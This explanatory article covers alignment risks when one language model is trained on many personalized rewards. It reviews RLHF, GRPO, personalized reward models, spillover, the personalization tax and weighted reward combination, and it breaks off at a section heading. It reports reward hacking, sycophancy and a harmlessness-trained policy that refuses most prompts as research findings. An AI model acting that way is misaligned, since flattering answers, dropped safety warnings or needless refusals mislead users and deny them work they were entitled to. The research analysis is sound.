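# Alignment risks of training one language model on many personalized rewards

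## How one model comes to be trained on many rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT on these models, and a single model serves enormous numbers of people who want different things from it. Some like terse answers, for example, while others like to chat. Companies therefore personalize their assistants by offering menus of personalities, boxes for standing instructions, and a memory of earlier conversations. Much of this works by adding text to the model's input. But some personalization happens in training, where some users' preferences change the numbers the model uses to compute everyone's answers.

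Training one model on many personalized rewards is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. A company that trains its model to be playful for people who asked for playfulness also wants it to stay serious for everyone else and honest with both groups, but the usual training procedure doesn't guarantee either.

### From predicting text to raising a score

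Developers begin with *pretraining*. They run trillions of tokens (chunks of words) through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can do little except continue a document. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. Asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the pretrained version named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

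The first part of that further training is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Because the model learns by imitation, somebody has to produce the good answers first, and for many qualities this is difficult. For example, judging which of two poems is better is much easier than writing a great one.

Hence the *reward model*. People (or, often now, other AI models) see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a second model to give each answer a score r, such that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

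P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person would choose it; a two-point lead gives 88%. Because r takes only a prompt and an answer as inputs, and not the person asking, an ordinary reward model blends the preferences of everyone who supplied comparisons. A *personalized reward model* also takes the user as an input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another.

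The last step is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The language model under training, which researchers call the *policy*, writes its own answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The whole arrangement goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it tries to maximize

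average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over answers y that the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of y's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero if the two models are still the same, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can raise its score while its answers get worse. Lambert lists padding and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they need correction) among the results, and calls the KL penalty the main defense.

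The defense has a gap for personas because both terms in the formula are averages over the training prompts. If every prompt in a training run asks for a sarcastic assistant, the model is penalized for drifting when it is being sarcastic but not for drifting in its ordinary voice.

### Grading answers against each other

To decide how strongly to reinforce an answer, the algorithm needs to know what score to expect. Older methods trained another large model to estimate this. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, dispenses with it: sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them with one another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula for the *advantage* of answer i:

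A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the prompt asks for a playful explanation of photosynthesis, and the policy writes four answers that score 9, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

Two features of this arithmetic matter for what follows. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the winning answer was lively, accurate and happened to compare chlorophyll to a tiny chef, then the liveliness, the accuracy and the chef all get +1.67. Over many prompts the irrelevant details should average out, but a detail that the reward model slightly favors will not. And the division by the standard deviation hides how slight the favor is. Scores of 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7 produce exactly the same four advantages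 as before, although the reward model now barely separates the answers. (Lambert notes that some researchers have proposed dropping the division for a related reason: it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers score alike.)

Standard GRPO keeps the KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. For example, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which describes how the company trained its first in-house reasoning model, uses an objective with no KL term. The objective does limit how much credit the policy can gain from changing an answer's probability in a single round of updates. But it measures that change against a recent version of the policy, which is also updated during training, so many small changes can still add up to a large one.

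The same report shows that training one model on many rewards is ordinary, even before personas and users add more. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models from a common starting point: one for science and competitive programming, one for software work and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The third model's rewards came from a reward model built on human preferences, AI judges with written criteria, and automatic checks such as word counts. The company then fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three specialists and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning.

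### Three places to put a preference

Suppose a user wants blunt feedback. A company can put that preference in the model's prompt, train it into the weights that all users share, or train it into separate weights used only for that user's conversations. These methods have very different possible side effects.

The least invasive way to personalize a model is to give it text. A *system prompt* (text that the developer places before the conversation) can describe a blunt character, and a user profile or a memory can record that the user dislikes sugarcoating. The text doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't affect other users' answers, and deleting it removes its effect. It can still harm the user. A profile, for instance, may make the model more inclined to agree with the person it describes. But the harm can't spread to anyone else unless the company later trains on the resulting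 conversations.

A persona set by a system prompt is also easier to break than one trained into the model, which is one reason a company might want to train a persona. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert reports on *Open Character Training* (2025), in which Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger gave models a character by several methods and then prompted them to drop it. Characters from a system prompt broke easily, while those from fine-tuning held up better.

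A company that trains a persona into shared weights puts the persona's system prompt in front of the training prompts and scores the answers with a reward for that persona. If the persona is blunt, the model might learn to be blunt only when the prompt asks for it, or it might learn to be blunt in general. Both behaviors earn the same reward in this training, because every prompt asks for bluntness. Adding training data without the persona can help the model learn the first behavior, if the reward for that data penalizes misplaced bluntness. Shared weights are thus the one arrangement in which a reward meant for some users can directly change the answers that others get. Withdrawing the persona later does not undo the change, because that removes the prompt but leaves the weights as they are.

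With separate weights, the company freezes the common model and trains a small add-on, an *adapter*, for each user. Bluntness trained for one user then cannot reach another's conversations, because the weights that carry it are not loaded there. But an adapter trained to please one person may still become sycophantic with that person or lose some of the underlying model's caution. The closest example in Lambert's lecture uses a separate copy of a small model for each persona, not each user. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic variants of Llama 3.1 8B all declined, each in its own manner. That is encouraging, though it is only one question. The separation also lasts only as long as the company doesn't train a shared model on the separate models' outputs. Microsoft AI's specialist models had separate weights, but the company deliberately passed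 their habits to the common model by training it on their answers.

### What ChatGPT offers, and what is public about the training

ChatGPT has all the usual forms of personalization. As of September 2026, OpenAI offers a default style and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to its help page, the choice changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. The personality also should not affect work products, so a user who has picked Friendly and asks for Python code should get plain code.

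In addition to choosing a personality, users can turn individual traits up or down. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists. Turning warmth down is supposed to leave the length and completeness of the answer unchanged. As with the personalities, OpenAI assumes that the manner of an answer can change without affecting its substance. Only measurement can show whether this holds when a model is trained on personalized rewards.

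*Custom instructions* are guidance that users write themselves, and OpenAI applies changes to them only to future conversations. Memory requires less effort from the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved facts, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads earlier conversations, condenses them into an up-to-date summary of the user, and adds that summary to the context of new conversations. If the user once mentioned being vegetarian, a later request for meal plans should produce vegetarian ones. These features all work through text that the model receives when it answers.

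As of mid-2026, Lambert describes character training, which shapes a model's traits and manner, as largely unexplored in the public literature. Anthropic has outlined a method for Claude in which the model writes questions that bear on a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. This builds one character for all users, the *default persona*, which appears unless a system prompt specifies another.

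Microsoft AI gives far more detail about its training in general, but its account of the reward design mentions no reward for a particular persona. The company treats a request to adopt a persona, such as answering as a history scholar, as one kind of instruction among many, and the general reward model or an AI judge scores how well the answer complies. A single style guide for tone sets a professional manner by default, allows playfulness when the user directly asks for it, and calls for warmth without sycophancy. So the company rewards its model for taking on whatever role a prompt requests, rather than training it on a fixed set of personas with a reward for each.

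OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest disclosure that a company trained the shared weights of a deployed product on a persona's own reward. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward specific to a personality called Nerdy, which it has since withdrawn. A verbal habit that this reward favored also appeared in answers to people who had never selected Nerdy.

None of these company documents describes training shared weights against reward models of individual users. The closest example is a ChatGPT setting: while it is on, OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models. One person's conversations can therefore affect the weights everyone uses, but OpenAI does not specify there what form the training takes, and pooling data from many accounts is different from fitting a reward to each user. OpenAI also describes an evaluation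 that rewards the model for using remembered facts correctly, but the criterion is the same for every user. Claims about what per-user rewards would do to a shared model therefore have to rest on persona-level evidence, experiments with smaller models, and reasoning from how the training works.

### Interference and spillover

Rewards used to train the same weights can affect one another in two ways. *Interference* occurs when training on a combined reward improves some objectives but makes another worse. For example, rewards for warmth and candor might both apply to an answer about a weak business plan, and the easiest way to increase the warmth reward may be to make the answer less candid. *Spillover* occurs when a behavior rewarded under one persona, or for one user, appears under other personas or for other users. This can happen without any conflict between rewards, even when only one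 persona is trained on a single reward.

Milder forms of both effects appear in training that involves no personas. Microsoft AI found that its model slowly got worse at complex reasoning during the final round of training on safety and style, unless some science and coding problems stayed in the mix. Earlier, it had found that training on science problems improved the model's software engineering, while training on software tasks barely changed its science results.

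Interference and spillover also need different checks. A developer can catch interference by tracking each reward separately during training, because it lowers a score that is already being measured. Spillover can occur without lowering any of those scores, because it appears in conversations where the reward that caused it never applied. To find it, the developer has to examine those conversations.

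## How a reward model learns one person's preferences, and where it fails

A personal reward model learns from a limited number of one person's choices, and it affects the shared language model only through the scores it assigns. If those scores misrepresent the person's preferences, training moves the shared model toward behavior nobody asked for, and that behavior may spill over into its responses to other people.

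Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula from the previous section that turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a choice. To fit it, developers compute a loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), for every recorded choice. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss.

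The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose Ana picks the shorter of two answers 95% of the time, and Ben picks the longer one 95% of the time. A reward model fitted to Ana alone would score the short answer 2.9 points higher, and one fitted to Ben alone would score it 2.9 points lower. In an equal mix of their choices, the short answer wins half the time, so the best-fitting gap is zero. The model would learn the same gap from two people who didn't care about length. The length of the trained model's answers then depends on whatever else the reward model favors, and GRPO can turn a negligible difference in scores into a full-sized update, as the previous section showed.

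If Ana supplies 70% of the comparisons, the short answer wins 68% of the time and its reward is about 0.75 points higher. The policy learns to give everyone short answers. Ana gets roughly what she wants, though the reward understates how strongly she prefers short answers, while Ben gets the answer he would have rejected 19 times out of 20.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to find users whose preferences differ from the majority's. It takes a majority vote on every pair of answers, then counts how often each user agrees with the result. In one of the paper's datasets, one user out of eight agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so choosing answers at random would have matched that user's preferences more often than following the majority.

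### Putting the user into the score

A personalized reward model computes r(x, y, u), where u represents the user. Designs differ in what u contains and how much of the model it can change.

The most direct design trains a separate reward model on each user's own comparisons. These models share only the pretrained model they start from. Given enough data, this should fit each person as well as anything can, and Dong and colleagues found it hard to beat. But it may need a lot of data. For one dataset, their reference point was individual models trained on 100,000 comparisons, and few chatbot users will ever supply even 1,000.

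A design that needs fewer resources keeps one model and puts an identifier, such as "user 417", before the prompt. All users share the same weights, so the model can only learn user 417's preferences through how those weights respond to the identifier. On the dataset where users disagreed most, this design failed to learn personal preferences, and adding data didn't help. It also can't personalize for a new user, because an identifier that never appeared in training carries no information.

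The third design replaces the identifier with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that training adjusts for each user. The reward model receives the embedding along with the prompt and the answer, and training maximizes a mixture of two terms:

α · log P(chosen beats rejected | x, u) + (1 − α) · log P(chosen beats rejected | x, u₀)

Here u₀ is a generic user representing everyone, so each of Ana's choices counts as evidence about both her and people in general. The objective is purely personal when α is 1 and reduces to that of the pooled model when α is 0. This method was the most accurate in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, beating separate models by up to 6%, presumably because it could use what the users had in common. It still needs extra training for each new user.

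*Variational preference learning* (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, works out the user's taste from examples. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) lays out the steps:

1. An encoder reads several comparisons that the user has already made. It outputs a bell-curve distribution, with a mean and a spread, over a short vector z that is meant to summarize the user's taste.
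2. During training, the program draws z at random from this distribution. At evaluation time it simply uses the mean.
3. A decoder takes z together with an embedding of the prompt and a new answer, and a small neural network turns them into a score.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) gives another training term, which penalizes distributions of z that are far from a standard normal distribution. All users share the encoder and the decoder. Only the past choices and the z computed from them are specific to each user, so a new user needs to make a few choices, but no retraining is needed.

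VPL's decoder may learn to ignore z, which reduces the model to a pooled reward model. This collapse is easy to miss. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for it by reversing every choice a user made, which creates a user with exactly the opposite taste. The encoder should place the two users far apart, but in a collapsed model z does not distinguish them. The study suggests two causes. Choices are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable while the decoder is learning, and the decoder can often predict a choice well enough from the text alone.

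*Low-rank* designs assume that people differ mainly in how they weigh a small set of common qualities. User i's score for an answer is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK · φ_K(x, y)

The functions φ are features that all users share, the weights w belong to one user, and the weighted sum is that user's reward. (Combining different people's rewards raises separate problems, covered in the next section.) Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. A short, cool answer has the values 3 and 1, and a long, warm one has 1 and 3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Ana's rewards for the two answers are 2.8 and 1.2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives her an 83% chance of choosing the short one. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, Ben's rewards are 1.4 and 2.6, which gives him a 77% chance of choosing the long one. In real systems, training finds the features, and they may not correspond to anything with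 a name.

A method called LoRe works this way, as does the more recent *PerSPL* (2026), which is built for users who provide few labels. In one PerSPL test, a new user supplies only 12 labeled pairs.

With 12 pairs, the fitted weights depend heavily on where the fitting starts. *Meta-learning* trains that starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply it to the low-rank formula and call the result Meta Reward Modeling. Training has an inner loop nested in an outer one. The inner loop starts from a common set of weights w₀ and adjusts them for one user with a single step on a tenth of that user's comparisons. The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths, then changes w₀ and the shared features so that the next single step will work better. Users whose preferences are still predicted poorly after the inner step count for more in the outer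 loop. For a new user, the system takes one or a few steps from w₀ and adjusts only two numbers, because it uses two features.

Another meta-learning method, *group preference optimization* (GPO, unrelated to GRPO), trains a small network to predict a person's next comparison from embeddings of their past ones. It doesn't change any weights for a newcomer. In tests by Dong and colleagues on simulated newcomers, GPO with 30 to 300 comparisons performed nearly as well as the models trained on 100,000.

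Some designs don't require comparisons. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared model to read a sample or two of a person's writing, reason in words about its style, and then score how closely a new text matches. This avoids the shortage of comparisons, but the score measures resemblance to the person's own writing, and people may want an assistant that writes quite differently from them.

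### When disagreement reveals the shared features

A weakness of the low-rank formula is that nobody observes the features directly. The system learns only from choices, and each choice reflects a weighted mixture of features, so the system has to infer both the features and their weights.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks when this is possible. The yardstick is *regret*: the reward a user loses, by that user's true score, when the system gives its own top-ranked answer instead of the one that really is best. Kang adds up the regret over all rounds of feedback. If the users are diverse enough, the total never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however long the system runs, and a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate achieves this. If they are not, then for any method in a broad class the worst-case total keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm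 of the number of rounds. (That is slow. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm.)

Users are "diverse enough" if any error in the shared features that would change some user's best answer can also be detected from some user's choices. Kang shows that this is true whenever the users' weight vectors span the whole feature space.

The number of disagreements is therefore a poor guide. Give Ana the weights (1, −1) on brevity and warmth, and Ben the weights (−1, 1). They disagree about every pair of answers, yet their choices reveal only one thing, the difference between brevity and warmth. A thousand more users like them would add nothing. A third user, Carla, with weights (1, 1), reveals the sum, and from the sum and the difference the system can work out both features. If Carla arrives late, features learned from Ana and Ben alone are no use for predicting what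 she likes. (Kang's theorems cover a fixed set of users, so the point about latecomers is an extrapolation from the same algebra.)

The proof assumes that true preferences have the low-rank form, that choices follow Bradley–Terry or its extension to longer lists, and that every user's favorite answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. It's unclear how much the diversity condition adds to these assumptions, because Kang's companion theorem, about learning from a fixed dataset, gets an equally fast rate from the same regularity conditions without requiring diversity. The experiments are simulations with ten users, ten features and up to 400,000 rounds of feedback. Kang suggests that a theory of this kind is needed to explain why personalized reward models beat pooled ones in some studies and lose in others, but doesn't measure the diversity of any real dataset, so it's still a hypothesis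 that diversity explains the mixed results.

### How accurate the scores are

Dong and colleagues, who compared eight methods on three datasets, reported the largest gains. In one dataset, P-SOUPS, the users are simulated personas with opposite demands on expertise, informativeness and style, and they disagreed on every pair of responses. Another, Personal-LLM, used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people, and they disagreed on 87% of pairs. Only the third, Reddit TL;DR, used human judgments. Its five annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts and disagreed on 49% of pairs.

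Where users disagreed strongly, the accuracy of the methods differed by up to 36%. On the human data, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. This is roughly as expected, since a personalized model can only improve on a pooled one where people differ. But the simulated users also make the task easier than real users would, because they never contradict themselves, while a person asked the same question twice may well give two answers. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark behind the second dataset, explicitly makes no claim that its users represent people faithfully. It builds each user as a weighted sum of existing reward models, which is also the structure that low-rank methods assume. Simulated users remain common in newer work. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests personalized reward models on three benchmarks,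 all with constructed or simulated preferences.

Cai and colleagues used human choices, and far fewer of them. One dataset, PRISM, records what 1,287 people preferred in about six conversations each with language models. The other was Reddit TL;DR again, now with 40 annotators and 100 training comparisons from each. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly, averaged over users.

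| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3 | 69.6 |

Most of the personalized methods perform about as well as the pooled model. Meta Reward Modeling performs better, and Cai and colleagues report relative gains of 1.4% and 1.9% over the best competing method. Those figures use embeddings from a newer pretrained reward model, whereas most of the competing methods used the older one. With the older embeddings, the lead is about half a percentage point.

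Accuracy is much lower for some users than the averages suggest. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, even Meta Reward Modeling ranked only about 38% of pairs correctly, which is below chance. Selection must explain some of this, because with around three test conversations per person, some people will score far below half by bad luck and end up in the lowest tenth. Still, a company that trained on these rewards could not tell the unlucky users from those whose preferences its model had learned in reverse.

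*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test meant to isolate personal taste. Each item has a question from a real person and a list of criteria that person wanted the answer to meet. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one to meet the criteria and one to miss them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged almost 5 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

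Gemini 3 Flash reached the highest accuracy of any reward model, 75.94%, in one of three subject areas. In the main test, Ma and colleagues withheld the user's profile from every model, so this score doesn't measure how well a leading model can judge an individual's taste. They attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between what the user wants and what people want generally. Raters also scored the rejected answers about half a point lower on helpfulness, which fits that explanation.

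When Ma and colleagues added raw profiles to the reward models' input, accuracy fell, apparently because the models had never learned to use such text. Accuracy recovered, and sometimes passed its original level, when a separate model first converted the profile into a list of likely criteria. Reward models built for personalization also did poorly. VPL and GPO scored between 58% and 68%, and PAL stayed near 50%. The test was hard for them because each user in the benchmark appears only once, while these methods are designed for several comparisons per user.

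*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used language models to write answers tailored to real users, based on their conversations. Human annotators judged 54.6% of the tailored answers to be no better than generic ones. Small reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the three annotators agreed with one another at just 0.325, and none of them was the user for whom the answer had been written. The reward models therefore predicted the annotators' ratings about as well as one annotator's ratings predicted another's, but how well they would predict the actual user's opinion is unknown.

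### The personalization tax

A reward model that fits Ana's preferences better may get worse at judging things her choices didn't cover. Dong and colleagues call this loss the *personalization tax*. To measure it, they took a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned copies on individual users' preferences, and ran the copies on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones. Performance on the safety and reasoning parts fell by up to 20%.

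Safety and reasoning dropped sharply on the two synthetic datasets, where the simulated users had strongly conflicting tastes. Both stayed about the same on Reddit TL;DR, the only dataset in the study with human annotators. Those annotators mostly agreed with each other, and fine-tuning changed little.

Personal taste may not have caused the drop. Fine-tuning on almost any data can erode skills that the data doesn't exercise, and the comparison was with the model before any fine-tuning. A fairer control would be another copy fine-tuned on the same amount of pooled data. The Reddit result is some evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop, since fine-tuning did little damage there, but choosing between summaries is also a narrower and tamer task than the other two.

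More importantly for shared models, the experiment measured only reward models, and no policy was trained on the damaged scores. Given how RLHF works, if a reward model has become worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, a policy trained on it would get a weaker training signal toward safety, and perhaps one in the wrong direction. But the effect on the policy could be much smaller or larger than 20%, depending on the KL penalty and the other rewards used in training.

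Personal information in a prompt can also weaken safety. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless memories about the user raised the success rate of attacks by 15.8% to 243.7% compared with assistants without memory. Unlike the tax, which comes from changed weights, this effect came from the text in the models' context.

### Ranking answers and producing them

Nearly all the results so far concern ranking accuracy, meaning whether the reward model scores the user's choice higher when given two finished answers. But a company wants to know whether the reward would make a language model write answers the user likes. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ranking accuracy predicts this.

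They used *reward-guided decoding*, which leaves the language model's weights alone. At each step the language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ · r

where π(token) is the model's probability for the token, r is the user's reward for the text so far, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The researchers then defined *policy accuracy* as the share of test pairs in which this combined score is higher for the answer the user chose.

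Reward models that ranked finished answers well often did poorly here. On Reddit TL;DR, a set of small per-user networks ranked 77% of pairs correctly, but their accuracy fell to 50–55% when combined with the language model, below the language model's 62–65% with no reward. LoRe was the exception and kept its accuracy of about 81% when combined with the language model. Across methods, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was between 0.08 and 0.31.

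Policy accuracy only compares existing answers, so Rezk and colleagues also evaluated what the systems wrote. They had each system write titles for papers from their abstracts, then measured the word overlap with the titles the researchers had given them. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, LoRe scored 45.97 and the pooled reward model 45.96, although the pooled model was nearly 20 points better at ranking. With no reward, the overlap was 45.46. Showing the language model a few relevant examples of the researcher's past preferences, with no reward model, gave 48.90.

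These results weaken the case for training on personal rewards. If a few examples in the prompt work better, a company can personalize without changing the weights that all users share. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its ranker picks the best of 64 candidate texts using only a profile of the user's past content, and it performs as well as VPL, which needs labeled comparisons from that user.

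But reward-guided decoding differs from RLHF because it needs a reward after every token, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score fragments poorly. Reinforcement learning usually scores the whole answer, which avoids this problem. The closest test of reinforcement learning comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained a language model against each of six general-purpose reward models and judged the outputs by the users' own criteria. The correlation between a reward model's rank on their benchmark and the rank of the policy it produced was 0.37. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. These figures are weak evidence because they rest on only six reward models, and the policies had half a billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant.

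### Thin data and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy finds answers that score highly but are not what the user wanted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shift in the kind of answer that reaches the reward model. People's comparisons determine the scores only for answers like those they have compared. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring answers of any kind, including kinds whose scores are little better than guesses.

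The fewer comparisons a person has made, the more room there is to guess wrongly. Take Ana's first 12 choices, and consider some irrelevant feature that one answer in every pair has and the other lacks, such as opening with a question. If the feature falls on the chosen side by coin toss, it will match all 12 choices once in 4,096 times. A language model's internal representation of text can encode thousands of features. Out of 10,000 independent ones, two or three would fit Ana's choices perfectly by luck. After 100 choices, practically none would. (Real features are correlated with one another, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

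Most such accidents are harmless, but some wouldn't be. For example, the short answers Ana chose might also have happened to leave out warnings. No one could tell from her choices whether she dislikes warnings or just likes brevity, and a reward model might learn some of each. A policy trained to raise that reward could then drop the warning about mixing two medicines, because answers without warnings score higher. All this assumes that Ana's choices honestly reflect what she wants, which a later section questions.

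Cai and colleagues say that designs with many personal parameters do poorly because they overfit to sparse feedback. Their own method is less prone to overfitting because 12 choices adjust only two numbers. Two numbers can't single out missing warnings unless one of the shared features already mixes warnings with something else. The drawbacks are that the model can't represent an unusual person well, and that a flaw in a shared feature affects the reward of everyone who gives that feature weight.

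*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooled rewards are easier to hack than personalized ones, because averaging contradictory choices produces spurious patterns that a policy can exploit. A measurement by Rezk and colleagues seems consistent with this. They had each reward model compare text it had guided with text generated without it. The pooled reward models scored the guided text higher in 84% to 100% of cases, although its overlap with what authors had actually written rose by a point or two at best and sometimes fell. The personalized methods scored the guided text higher less often, in about 74% of cases for LoRe and about 50% for VPL.

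That measures something close to reward hacking, and the pooled models did worst. But it doesn't settle the question about thin data, because the pooled and personal models differed in design as well as in the amount of data behind them. A reward that hardly influences the text will also rarely score that text as an improvement, so VPL's 50% could mean that it resists hacking or just that it has little effect on the text.

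None of the experiments above directly tests the argument that sparse personal data makes reward hacking easier. Its general premise has experimental support, though not from work on individual users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing a policy hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its performance under a better one. The sparse-data results of Cai and colleagues show low accuracy on held-out choices, but they don't show a policy exploiting those errors.

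The usual safeguards can miss the problem if they rely on the same reward model. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a policy on different users' reward models one after another, saves a copy after each stage, and gives each user the copy that scores highest on that user's reward model. If Ana's reward model scores responses too highly when they leave out warnings, this step will tend to give her the copy that omits warnings most. Later copies have also been trained on earlier users' rewards, so one user's mistaken reward could in principle affect the copy another user receives.

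A direct test would be to fit rewards to 10, 100 and 1,000 choices from the same people, train a policy on each reward with the same KL penalty, and ask those people which policy's answers they prefer.

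## How several rewards interact when they score the same answer

Even if a reward model captured Ana's taste perfectly, a company would also want the answers she gets to be accurate and safe, so other reward models and automatic checks would score the same answers. The training algorithm needs one number per answer, so the developer has to combine these scores, and the method they choose affects which qualities improve and which get worse.

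In *multi-objective RLHF*, each answer receives a vector of rewards, (r_1, …, r_M), with one entry per objective. Usually no policy is best on every objective, so developers look for good trade-offs. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all such policies.

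The table shows what happened when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores come from the same reward models that they used in training. (Safe RLHF, MGDA and GAPO are methods explained below.)

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
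| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

The policy trained only on harmlessness got its high score by refusing to answer most prompts. Neither single-reward policy dominates the other or GAPO. But GAPO dominates Safe RLHF and MGDA, so by these scores it is the best of the three for any mix of helpfulness and harmlessness a user might want.

### The weighted sum

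Turning several rewards into one number is called *scalarization*, and the simplest way to do it is a weighted sum:

s(x, y) = w_1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_M · r_M(x, y)

The weights determine how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. If warmth and accuracy have equal weights, a policy's combined reward rises when it loses 0.2 points of accuracy and gains 0.3 points of warmth.

If all the weights are positive and training really finds the maximum, the result lies on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But varying the weights may not reach every point on the front. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies, with warmth and accuracy scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None of them dominates another, yet the balanced policy never wins. Its sum is 0.45 for any weights that add up to 1, while the better of the other two always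 gets at least 0.5. (Switching at random between the two extremes would average 0.5 on both objectives, but no single answer would be balanced.)

Weights can also fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition math with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A small model learned to stay under the limit within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. They then lowered the weight on length for a larger model. The share of overlong answers barely changed when the weight went from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

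Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. A short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With the researchers' own training algorithm, accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A company could likewise give a persona's warmth reward only to accurate answers. It would need a reliable way to check accuracy, which exists for math problems but not for most conversations.

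GRPO, the algorithm that grades answers against each other, can strengthen an answer that earns two rewards no more than an answer that earns one. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and one of them earns nothing. If the other is correct but too long, it earns one reward, and the totals are 0 and 1. If it is correct and short, it earns both, and the totals are 0 and 2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues normalize each reward separately before adding them, which makes the advantage twice as large when the answer earns both. In 15 comparisons on math benchmarks, their method always produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO, and it was more accurate in 10.

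### Alternatives to fixed weights

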